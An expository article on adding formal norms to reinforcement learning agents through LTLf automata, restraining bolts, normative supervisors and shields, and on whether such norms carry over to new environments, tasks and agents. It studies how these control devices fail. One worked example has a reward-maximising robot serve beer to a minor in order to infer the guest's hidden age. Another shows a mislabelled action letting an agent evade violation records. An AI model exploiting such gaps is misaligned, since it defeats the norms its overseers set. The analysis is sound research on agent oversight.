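# Restraining Bolts, Normative Supervisors and Shields: Moving Norm Automata Between Environments, Tasks and Agents

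## What it means to attach a norm to an agent and move it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward stands for a task, such as winning a game or delivering parcels, but it rarely covers everything people expect of whoever does that task. A delivery robot, for example, should also keep off the cycle path and stay out of private gardens. Such expectations are norms. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have tried to add norms to a learning agent from outside. They write the norm in a formal language, compile it into a small machine or a set of rules that registers violations, and connect this to the agent without changing the agent's own design.

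A norm stored in its own component is easy to copy for use on another map, for another task or on another robot. It is much less clear whether the second agent will obey it. The written rule's effect on behaviour depends on sensors, numerical values and often a whole training process, each of which is specific to a particular setting.

### The travelling merchant

Several papers use the same toy world, which comes from *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni. A merchant crosses a grid from its home to a market on the far side. Some cells have trees, where it can extract wood, and others have rocks, where it can extract ore. Bandits attack in the dangerous cells, and the merchant can end an attack by fighting or by unloading its goods and giving them up. It can also try to escape, but this always fails in the published experiments.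 The merchant earns points for every resource it gathers and every item it unloads at the market, and loses points for unloading anywhere else. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) first trained this merchant without norms. After 3,000 practice runs, it took the route with the most resources and fought its way through the dangerous cells.

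The standard description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. A state is a situation the merchant can be in, including which cell it stands on, what it carries, whether bandits are attacking and whether the sun is down. The actions are what the merchant can do in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action, and the reward is the number of points the action brings. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is awkward for norms, because many of them concern the past. For example, the merchant's current cell doesn't show whether the merchant has visited the market since leaving home.

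A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare two policies one adds up the reward each can expect, counting later rewards for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in state s is the expected total:

V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Neufeld and colleagues work through a small map with one dangerous cell, one rock and one tree. Extracting a resource brings 50 points, selling it brings 100, and γ is 0.9. Without norms, a merchant that starts in the dangerous cell, fights its way out, takes the ore at step two and sells it at step ten has a value of 50 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 75. If it also takes the wood at step four and sells both at step ten, the value is 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.9⁴ + 200 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 143. The wood therefore adds about 68 points, and a rule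 against cutting trees has to outweigh that gain.

The merchant does not begin with any of these figures. It has no model of the world and must find out by acting, which is why the method is called model-free. In Q-learning, the most common technique of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action: the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it corrects the estimate a little:

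Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the merchant in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for cutting the tree is still 0, cutting brings 50 points, and the best estimate in the next state is 40. The target is then 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 86, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 8.6. After enough practice, the merchant takes the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network produces the estimates or the policy, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

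Plain Q-learning combines a fine for breaking a norm with the price of wood in the same Q-values, so nobody can later extract the norm from the Q-table and use it elsewhere.

### Norms in ordinary words

An obligation requires something of the agent. A prohibition forbids something, and logicians usually treat it as an obligation not to do it. A permission allows something. In the work on the merchant, permissions serve only as exceptions. For example, the merchant is forbidden to extract wood, except when it carries none. The set of norms in force for an agent is its norm base.

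Most norms are conditional, meaning that they apply only once some trigger has occurred. For example, a driver's duty to stop for pedestrians at a crossing applies only when someone is there. Many norms also have a deadline. "Be at the market before sunset" comes into force when the merchant is at home, and it is an achievement obligation because a single visit before the deadline fulfils it. A maintenance obligation is stricter, since the required condition must hold at every step until the deadline. A punctual obligation, such as stopping at a red light, applies at a single moment.

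The awkward case is the contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because the agent has broken another norm. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language article by two of the researchers, gives an example from driving. Drivers must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to open a wider gap in front. The norm base that Neufeld and colleagues call "pacifist" has a similar obligation for the merchant. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it breaks that norm and is attacked there, it must unload its goods and not fight.

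Norms differ here from ordinary safety constraints. A constraint such as "never hit a wall" describes what the system must do, and a run that breaks it is a failure. Norms describe ideal behaviour, and when an agent breaks one, the norm base may still specify what it should do next.

### Labels

The norms above use words like "market", "danger" and "sunset", while the merchant's state consists of coordinates and counters. Labels connect the two. A label is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given step, and the labelling function is the sensor or program that determines which labels are true. When the merchant stands on the blue cell at dusk with ore in its bag, the function returns "at market", "has ore" and "sundown". Some norms are about what the agent does and not only where it is, so in a follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*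 by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), the function reads both the state and the chosen action.

A norm automaton reads only labels. It is compiled from a formula in LTLf, a logic for expressing "always", "eventually" and "until" over runs that end. Its internal state changes as labels arrive, so that state carries information about earlier events that the merchant's current cell doesn't record.

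The agent does not need to see the labels itself. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) starts from the premise that the agent and the authority that imposes the rule observe the same world through different sensors. In its example, a robot serving drinks at a party knows where the drinks and guests are but cannot tell the guests' ages, so a rule against serving alcohol to minors depends on information that only the attached device has.

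In the merchant's grid, the labels are given and always correct, but outside a grid they have to be produced and can be wrong. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, grant that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and argue that another technique, such as object detection from images, could supply it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it shifts the difficulty to the detector. A detector that detects danger in one environment may miss it in another, and the automaton cannot correct the mistake.

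### Three ways of attaching a norm

**Rewards and penalties.** A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, adds reward when the run satisfies a formula. As Tulcan (2026) explains in *Built to Behave*, the normative restraining bolt instead uses formulas that describe violations, and the agent loses reward when one of them comes true. In both versions the agent also sees the automaton's current state, so it can act differently before and after a visit to the market. These rewards and penalties work only through learning, so a merchant that has finished training and just follows its policy has to train again before a change in penalties affects what it does. Neufeld and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the normative bolt. Their ordered version partly addresses it by keeping separate estimates for each norm, which lets them suspend a norm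 and bring it back.

A normative supervisor corrects an agent's chosen actions without changing its learned policy. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, a module uses a rule base to work out which of the currently possible actions comply, and steps in only when the policy's choice would break a norm. If no action complies, it offers the least bad ones. Much of the appeal is that the norms can change while the agent is running, whereas norms trained into a policy require retraining from scratch at every amendment.

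**Removing actions beforehand.** A shield is computed from a safety rule and a model of the environment. Before the agent chooses, the shield can remove every action that might lead to a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent need not learn whatever the shield enforces. A shield can work during training and after it, so an agent that is already trained can keep its policy. The guarantees hold only relative to the model, so the shield does not protect against dangers the model leaves out.

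These categories overlap, so it is better to classify a device by what it does to the agent than by its name. A shield can also correct the agent by letting it choose and then overwriting an unsafe choice. The 2022 paper on the supervisor describes its module both as correcting the policy's choice and as filtering the list of actions before the policy chooses. The supervisor in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) can mask actions, add punishments or do both.

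Avoiding retraining also has a drawback. The old policy was the best plan for a merchant without norms, but it may be a poor plan once some of its actions are forbidden. For example, if the merchant must reach the market before sunset, a device that checks only whether the next step breaks a rule would detect the problem at dusk, when it is too late to get there. A shield could detect it earlier, given a model that covers the whole journey. The fined merchant of Neufeld and colleagues had no model, but it had been trained with the fine, and it took a shorter and less profitable road from the start.

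### What can change and what can carry over

Suppose a norm automaton has produced compliant behaviour in one agent, pursuing one task reward in one environment. If the environment, the task reward or the agent changes but the automaton does not, does the new combination still comply? If not, what has to be rebuilt?

A change of environment can mean a new map, or the same map with different dynamics, such as bandits from whom the merchant sometimes escapes. A change of task reward leaves the environment as it was but changes what the agent is rewarded for. For example, if the price of wood doubles, cutting trees becomes more tempting. The agent can change in its senses (a camera in place of grid coordinates), its actions (a merchant that can also ride) or its learning algorithm (a neural network in place of a table). A new robot in a new building will often bring several of these changes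 at once, but they cause problems in different parts of the system, and a test that mixes them cannot show which one caused a failure.

What one might carry over also comes in separate parts. For the sunset norm, in the 2024 experiment, they were these:

| Part | What it was for the merchant |
|---|---|
| Norm automaton | A record of whether the duty to reach the market is dormant, in force or violated |
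| Labelling function | The program that reports "at home", "at market" and "sundown" |
| Penalties or model | A fine of 50 points for a violation |
| Trained policy | The shorter, less profitable road |

The automaton is easy to copy because it contains no map or prices, but the labelling function depends on the map. If it reports "at market" whenever the merchant stands on a certain cell, and the new map has a field there, the automaton will record the duty as fulfilled when the merchant is standing in the field. The fine of 50 came from trial and error with one map and one set of prices. A shield has no fine, but it has a model of the environment, which can also go out of date. The policy is the most tied to the original environment, because it lists what to do in states that may not exist in the new one.

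De Giacomo and colleagues divide their own software along similar lines. They write that the core programs for the agent and the bolt do not depend on the domain, while the sensors and the formulas do. A formula can therefore be reused only where its vocabulary applies. For example, a rule about the order in which to knock out bricks in a video game has no meaning in a party setting. Within the video game, though, they attached the same bolt to two players with different abilities, and each learned its own way of following the rule. The norm therefore carries over if the new policy complies with it, even if that policy differs from the old one.

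To be fair, that test must measure how much of the task the agent still completes as well as whether it keeps the norm. On the map in the follow-up paper by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant cannot reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. With the prohibition on dangerous areas as its only norm, it circled near its home until time ran out, fully complying but selling nothing. In another experiment, Neufeld and colleagues kept the same formula for the prohibition, added the duty to unload when attacked, and switched on an option that forces the merchant to keep moving toward the market. The merchant then crossed the first dangerous area, gave up its goods there, and avoided the second.

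## Turning a written norm into an automaton

### A language for runs that end

While the merchant crosses the grid, the labelling function produces a list: the labels that are true at the first step, those that are true at the second, and so on until the episode ends. Logicians call such a list a trace. An LTLf formula is true or false of a trace. It combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and with operators for time:

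| Operator | Written | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ◦φ | there is a next step, and φ is true there |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ is true now or at a later step, and φ is true at every step before that |
| Eventually | ◇φ | φ is true now or at a later step |
| Always | □φ | φ is true now and at every later step |

"Next" and "until" are the basic pair. ◇φ is short for "true until φ", and □φ for "not eventually not φ".

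The parent logic, LTL, has the same operators but describes runs that never end, so some formulas have a different meaning in it. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example of □◇φ, which means that φ is true infinitely often on an endless run, but only that φ is true at the last step of a finite run, because nothing comes later. They also point out that LTLf is weaker than finite automata, since no formula picks out exactly the traces of even length. LTLf therefore cannot express a norm such as "pay the toll on every second visit", but LDLf, the extension they propose, can.

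### From the formula to the machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them final, and a transition function δ. Given the current state and the set of labels true at this step, δ returns exactly one next state. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in a final state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

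In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi build the automaton in two stages. The first stage splits each temporal operator into a condition to check now and a condition to pass to the next step. For example, φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. Each state of the first machine is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The "or" leaves a choice about which set to carry forward, so this machine is nondeterministic. It can have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices succeeds. With n subformulas, it can have up to 2ⁿ states. The second stage removes the choice by tracking all the states the first machine could be in. If the first machine has N states, the second can have up to 2^N. Four subformulas could thus give 2¹⁶ states, or 65,536,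 and five could give more than four billion.

Automata built from norms rarely come near this double-exponential bound. Neufeld and colleagues note that the size depends mainly on how many temporal operators a formula has and how deeply they nest, and the norms in the merchant's world need only one or two. *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on combining temporal logic with deep learning, also describes the automata as often quite small in practice. In the experiments in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), only 30 of 1,145 benchmark problems from a synthesis competition reached the 300-second time limit while the software was building automata. Those benchmarks are not norms, so they show only that the worst case is uncommon.

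Someone writing a norm who expects the automaton to be too large can also write the condition in the past tense. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that this reduces the worst-case blow-up from doubly to singly exponential. The condition has to be in the past tense from the start, because translating between the past-tense and future-tense versions also takes a lot of computation.

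### Why no formula states an obligation

Translating "p is obligatory" as □p, "p is always true", gives permission the wrong meaning. In most deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission), an action is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. If "forbidden" is □¬p, then "permitted" has to be ◇p, "p will happen at some point", but a permitted action may never happen.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses a fictional privacy act to show that the LTL formulas for a law can all be true of illegal behaviour. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information unread makes amends. It also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori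 put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. Yet his LTL formulas for the act are all true of this run. Under the formulas, collecting personal information counts as having permission to collect it, so the ban on collecting medical information lapsed.

Governatori grants that this defeats one formalisation and not LTL as such. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply with three formulas that sort all possible runs under the same act into fully compliant, weakly compliant (the company broke a rule but made amends) and violating. The last one is

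◇(¬court order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed)))

where ∨ means "or", and it correctly catches the company. Governatori had already dismissed this kind of solution as useless, because people must first work out for themselves which norms hold when. That is a fair complaint about using LTL for legal reasoning, but it matters less to someone who has already settled what a norm requires and wants a machine to watch for violations.

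In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues proved that the first kind of translation is impossible. Suppose some LTL formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true on exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would then mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation would be true on every run. On any run that complies with the obligation, the formula and its negation would both be true, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that truth and compliance coincide for permissions as well as obligations. Neufeld and colleagues therefore don't require the formula to mean the obligation, only to be true on exactly the runs that comply.

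### Describing the violation

For the normative restraining bolt, the automaton should accept the runs that break the norm. This approach goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced deontic logic to the logic of necessity. On his account, an obligation to do p means that failing to do p necessarily brings a sanction. In the bolt, an LTLf formula defines the failure, and a penalty replaces the sanction, though the designer must still choose its size.

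A formula for compliance would also distinguish compliant runs from violating ones, but it is true whenever nothing has triggered the norm. Its automaton therefore starts in a final state, and an agent rewarded in final states would be rewarded for doing nothing. A formula for violation stays false until the agent violates the norm, so its automaton doesn't reach a final state before then.

Neufeld and colleagues give one pattern for each kind of norm, where β is the trigger, α the required condition and δ the deadline:

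| Norm | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | ◇(red light ∧ ¬stop) |
| Maintenance obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | ◇(picks up parcel ∧ (¬delivered U on cycle path)) |
| Achievement obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | ◇(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)) |
| Permission to do α as an exception to a ban under β₁ | ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) | ◇(extract ∧ at tree ∧ ¬has wood) |

The permission's formula earns a reward as large as the penalty for violating the ban. When a merchant without wood cuts a tree, both formulas come true and the reward cancels the penalty. The automaton for the ban still registers a violation, which matters if it is used as a log.

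Going the other way, from violations back to a full logic of obligation, is harder. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines obligations through violations and gets odd results. For example, its logic can't handle two obligations with different deadlines at once, and a duty to do two things before a deadline does not imply a duty to do each. The bolt avoids these problems because each norm has its own formula and is never derived from another norm.

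### One automaton, step by step

Take the norm "once you leave home, reach the market before sundown", with the formula in the achievement row above. Its automaton has three states:

- **Dormant** is the initial state. The automaton stays there until "at home" is true, and then moves to "in force".
- **In force** means that the merchant still has to reach the market. If "at market" comes true first, the automaton returns to "dormant". If "sundown" comes true first, or both come true together, it moves to "violated".
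- **Violated** is the final state, and it has no exit.

Here are two runs that differ only in when the sun goes down and how far the merchant has got:

| Step | Labels, first run | State afterwards | Labels, second run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at home | in force | at home | in force |
| 2 | at tree | in force | at tree | in force |
| 3 | none | in force | at rock | in force |
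| 4 | at market | dormant | sundown | violated |
| 5 | at market, sundown | dormant | at market, sundown | violated |

In the second run, reaching the market at step 5 doesn't help. But if the episode had ended at step 3, there would have been no violation, because "until" requires the sun to go down.

The missing exit is a problem when the merchant makes the trip every day. After one late arrival the automaton would stay in "violated", so being late once would look the same as being late every evening. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton for an achievement or punctual obligation as soon as it reaches its final state, and count one violation each time. In the second run, the automaton would be dormant again after step 4. If the merchant then goes home, sets out the next morning and is late again, the automaton counts a second violation. The 2024 paper added this as a special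 rule, and Neufeld and colleagues later built it into the definition of the extended MDP, the decision problem whose states combine the merchant's with the automaton's.

With the formula as written, the trigger and the deadline are both true when the merchant is at home after dark. Because of the reset, every step it spends there then counts as a new violation. Adding "¬sundown" to the trigger solves this.

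A maintenance obligation needs a different reset. Suppose a delivery robot must keep off the cycle path from when it picks up a parcel until it delivers it. If the automaton went back to "dormant" after the first violation, it would count no more violations until the next pickup, even if the robot stayed on the path for the rest of the trip. So the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, normally "in force", and counts every further step on the path. The same reset would be wrong for the merchant, because "sundown" stays true all night and the automaton would count a violation at every step until morning. For a punctual obligation the two resets are equivalent, since its automaton has only an initial and a final state.

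The maintenance reset goes wrong in one case. If the robot is already on the cycle path when it picks up the parcel, the state just before the violation is "dormant", so the automaton returns there and misses the continuing violation during the rest of the ride.

### Duties that follow a violation

One might try to join the pacifist merchant's two norms, on avoiding danger and on unloading when attacked, in a single compliance formula:

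□¬at danger ∧ □((at danger ∧ attack) → unload)

The second half adds nothing, because a merchant that satisfies the first half is never in danger and so satisfies the second automatically. Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, the whole formula is false whether it unloads or fights, so it has no reason to prefer unloading. Neufeld and colleagues (2022) prove in general that, under full compliance, removing the contrary-to-duty obligation leaves an equivalent formula.

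They also consider weak compliance, under which a run is acceptable if the agent makes up for each violation by keeping the matching contrary-to-duty obligation. Then the first norm is usually the one that no longer constrains the agent. The merchant can walk into danger at any time, provided that it unloads. This suits the privacy act, where destroying the data makes up for the violation. The "gentle murder" puzzle from deontic logic has two rules: do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently. Weak compliance does not suit this puzzle, because it would allow anyone to kill as long as they did it gently.

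The normative restraining bolt represents the two norms separately, as ◇at danger and ◇(at danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), each with its own automaton and penalty. A merchant that stays out of danger breaks neither norm, one that enters and unloads breaks the first, and one that enters and fights breaks both, so worse behaviour gets a larger total penalty. Neufeld and colleagues report that without the reset, the merchant would not have avoided the second dangerous area on its map, because it would have lost points either way after the first violation.

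### Generating formulas from a rule base

Writing formulas by hand becomes tedious as the norm base grows, since each exception has to be written into the conditions of the rule it limits. The 2022 paper therefore includes an algorithm that produces LTL compliance formulas from norms in defeasible deontic logic, a rule language with exceptions and priorities. For every possible set of labels, a theorem prover works out what is obligatory, and the algorithm marks the set as a bad state if any obligation is unmet. The resulting formula requires the agent to always avoid bad states. With 20 labels there are more than a million sets to check, but the check runs only once, before training.

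State labels alone give wrong results when a norm concerns an action. For example, a car at a red light would be in a bad state even if the driver is about to stop. A second algorithm therefore describes each action by the labels before and after it, so that cutting a tree becomes "at tree" followed by "at wood". But a merchant that walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood on the ground produces the same two labels, so a ban on cutting would also forbid that move. The later papers on restraining bolts avoid this problem by adding the chosen action to the labels.

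The other limit concerns contrary-to-duty obligations. For the pacifist norms, the algorithm produced a formula equivalent to □¬at danger, and the merchant could not leave its home area. When Neufeld and colleagues removed the first norm to get weak compliance, the best path led through both dangerous areas. A normative supervisor with the same norms produced the intended behaviour. The shielding software was not ready, so the researchers picked the best compliant paths by hand, and the comparison therefore tests the formulas rather than a learning method.

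### Stating the obligation directly

A rival approach keeps an operator for "ought". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a stit logic, a logic of agency whose name is short for "sees to it that". This logic can express that an agent ought to see to it that, with a probability of at least 0.85, it avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal. LTLf has no such thresholds. In the stit logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever results from acting optimally under some measure of value. Makarova and Abbas leave that measure implicit and use the content of the obligation as a constraint on the task.

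Their algorithm needs neither an automaton nor a penalty. It starts from a policy that meets the constraint and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it switches to a better action if there is one among those that keep the probability high enough. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that no single change of action can improve without breaking the constraint.

Such a policy can still be far from the best. On a six-state grid where the agent had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random choices help the algorithm move on from such policies, but on the same grid with the hazard constraint, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs even with the most successful setting.

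The approach has a clear drawback for moving norms between environments. The constraint refers only to labels and could be copied, but the algorithm needs every new environment's transition probabilities, which the model-free merchant never has. Makarova and Abbas also set aside conflicts between norms for now. Their approach states a duty more faithfully, but the restraining bolt's separate automata already handle a wider range of norms.

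### Why the automaton can move

The market automaton has three states, reads three labels, and contains no map or prices. The extended MDP pairs the automaton's state with the merchant's own state, so a new map changes the merchant's part without changing the automaton. Norms can also move one at a time, because in the construction from *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), a new formula only adds its own automaton and leaves the existing ones as they are. Every addition enlarges the learning problem, though. Three automata with three states each can multiply the number of states by 27.

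The exception is a norm that names an action, such as "unload" or "extract". If someone copies the pacifist norms to a robot that has no action called "unload", then "¬unload" is always true, and the automaton registers a violation at every step of an attack, whatever the robot does. Under a ban on "extract", a robot whose action for felling trees has a different name can clear the whole forest without a recorded violation, unless someone updates the labelling function.

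## The restraining bolt and its use on different agents

A compiled norm has no effect until something connects it to an agent. The original restraining bolt does this only by giving the agent extra reward and showing it the automaton's current state. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that this lets one agent learn from different bolts and one bolt work on different agents. They support the claim with a theorem and several small experiments. The theorem needs an assumption that its proof doesn't state, and the experiments test less than one might expect.

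### Two descriptions of the same party

The restraining bolt started as a way to give new rules to an agent with cheap sensors. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robotic paddle that plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks bricks out of a wall. The paddle perceives its own position and the position and velocity of the ball. Suppose someone wants it to clear the columns from left to right. Checking this rule requires knowing which bricks are still there, and the paddle might need a much more expensive sensor for that. The researchers left the paddle as it was and had a separate program watch the bricks.

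By 2019 this program had become the restraining bolt, and the robot at the party illustrated it. The robot earns reward for deliveries. Without a bolt, it learns the shortest way to bring one item to anybody, since it can't remember who has already received what. The bolt requires it to serve every person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt's labels describe each guest's identity, age and items received. For simplicity, the paper assumes these labels do not overlap with the robot's own features.

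Formally, a restraining bolt is a set of labels and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a formula in LTLf or its extension LDLf and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. At every step, the bolt reads the labels and updates each formula's automaton. It then sends the agent the automaton states, plus the reward rᵢ for every automaton in a final state. A guest's age reaches the robot only through any change it causes in the automaton states.

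If the labels report each delivery as it happens, the automaton for two guests has to record which of four deliveries the robot has made. That takes 2⁴ = 16 states, plus one for a run that has already broken the rule. The robot can receive the current state as a number, and De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, point out that a single integer variable is enough for any bolt. Learning can still become slow, because the same rule needs more than a million states for ten guests.

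### From the party to an ordinary learning problem

The extended MDP has states of the form (q₁, …, qₘ, s), where s is the robot's own state and each q is the state of one automaton. The reward for a step from s to s′ by action a is

R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every i whose new automaton state qᵢ′ is final

where R is the task reward. To keep a compliance formula such as "never serve alcohol to a minor" from paying out at every step, a designer can use a special label, Done, which becomes true when the episode is over, and write the formula so that it pays only then.

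By the theorem, ordinary reinforcement learning on this extended MDP solves the restrained problem. The proof first joins the two descriptions into a state (s, ℓ), where ℓ is the set of labels true now. Each action leads to the next pair with fixed but unknown probabilities. The bolt's rewards depend on past pairs, so the next step adds the automaton states q, which record as much of the past as the formulas need. This gives an ordinary MDP with states (q, s, ℓ). The robot cannot see ℓ, so the last step removes it, leaving (q, s).

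If this works, any standard algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the extended MDP also finds one for the robot with its bolt. The bolt looks easy to move between agents because nobody has to write down how the robot's features relate to the labels. The world (or a simulator) supplies that relation while the robot acts.

### The hidden assumption

Removing ℓ is legitimate only if the value of a situation doesn't depend on it. The proof notes that the next automaton state q′ follows from the present state q and the next labels ℓ′, so that the current labels are not needed. From this it concludes that

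P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

The next labels do determine q′, but the equation doesn't follow from this, because the current labels may affect which next labels are likely. The joint process at the start of the argument explicitly allows this. The equation is therefore an extra assumption that, given the automaton state and the robot's own state, the current labels don't help predict what happens next. It would be enough to make the somewhat weaker assumption that they don't help predict the next automaton state and the next robot state.

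A label that is hidden and persistent can break this. Imagine a party with one guest, who is a minor with probability ½ and of course remains one all evening. There are two rounds. In each round the robot picks beer or juice at the bar, delivers it and walks back. Its task reward is 6 points for beer and 1 for juice. The bolt adds 10 points whenever the robot has just made a permitted delivery, and beer for a minor is not permitted. The automaton is "on" just after a permitted delivery and "off" otherwise, so it is always off by the time the robot is back at the bar. Ignoring discounting, each round brings these points:

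| Drink | Guest is an adult | Guest is a minor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Juice | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At the bar, the robot's state and the automaton's state are the same whether the guest is an adult or a minor. But serving beer always turns the automaton on for an adult and never for a minor, so the equation is false. Serving beer twice earns 32 points with an adult and 12 with a minor, so the value depends on the hidden label.

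The theorem's conclusion fails too. Any policy that chooses from the present state alone averages 22 points over the evening, even if the robot's state includes the number of the round. A robot with memory can average 11 + (16 + 11)/2 = 24.5 by serving beer first, then serving beer again if the automaton turns on and juice if it doesn't. This policy uses only the history of automaton states and robot states, which the paper's definition of a solution allows. It also gives beer to a minor half the time to find out the guest's age, whereas a robot that serves only juice never breaks the rule. The bolt makes the agent maximise total reward, even when that means breaking the norm.

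The designer can repair this example by adding the formula ◇minor with a reward of zero. Its automaton changes state as soon as the bolt reads the guest's age, and the robot observes the change. If this happens before the first drink, the robot can serve beer to adults and juice to minors, averaging 27 points with no violations. However, this reveals the guest's age to the robot, and the design was supposed to keep that kind of information separate.

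Research on reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, addresses the same issue more explicitly. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the labels are a function of the environment's state, the action and the next state. An agent that observes the full state therefore has all the information that determines the labels, and the gap does not arise. For agents that see only part of the state, *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) defines a "perfect" machine as one whose state, together with the agent's observation and action, is enough to predict the next observation and reward. This is essentially what the bolt's theorem needs. However, *Learning Reward Machines* searches for an automaton that predicts well, while a bolt's automaton comes from a norm and is not guaranteed to predict anything beyond its own formula.

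In the simulated party experiment, two people sit at fixed, known tables. If the same one is always the minor, the robot can use its own location in place of the missing label and learn that serving beer at that table brings no bonus. Because the learned rule is about the table, the same policy will serve beer to the minor if the guests swap seats, although the bolt is unchanged and will register the violation.

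The assumption is strictly false in Breakout, because neither the paddle's state nor the automaton's state records which bricks are left in a half-cleared column, and those bricks affect where the ball goes next. The paddle still learned to follow the rule. When the assumption fails, an optimal policy is no longer guaranteed, but the agent may still find a good one.

### What training does and doesn't guarantee

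De Giacomo and colleagues connect three programs: a simulator, a bolt and a learning agent. The simulator sends the current state to the bolt and the agent, which each read it through their own virtual sensors. The agent learns with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. To speed up learning, the bolt gives part of its reward early, as the automaton gets closer to a final state. They plan to train the agent in simulation and then run its policy in the real world, so the simulator has to reproduce everything that matters for both the task and the rule.

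An episode ends when the agent satisfies the formula, can no longer satisfy any formula, or has used up its actions. This is sensible for tasks, but it would not work for contrary-to-duty obligations, because if every violation ends the episode, the agent never practises what it should do afterwards.

The paper states that the bolt does not guarantee compliance during or after training. During training the agent must explore, and with the exploration setting of 0.2, roughly one action in five is random. After training, the agent may still fail to comply because a bolt's author can use any labels and any formula, including ones that no behaviour of this agent could satisfy. The bolt's rewards also need a suitable scale relative to the task reward, and the paper does not address how to choose it.

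To prove that a trained policy complies, one has to model how the agent's actions change the labels, and can then apply model checking, an automatic method for verifying a system against a formula. The bolt is easy to move between agents because it doesn't require such a model, but proving compliance would require building one for each new agent.

### One bolt on two players

These are the runs whose results De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020:

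| Environment | Agent | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | Paddle that moves and fires | Clear columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | Paddle that only moves | Clear columns from left to right | 1 hour |
| Sapientino | Robot that moves in four directions | Visit two cells of each colour, in order | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino | Robot that has to turn | Visit three cells of each colour, in order | 1 hour |
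| Cocktail party | Serving robot | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid | Robot that moves in four directions | Complete ten tasks | 5 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid | Robot that has to turn | Complete ten tasks | 15 minutes |

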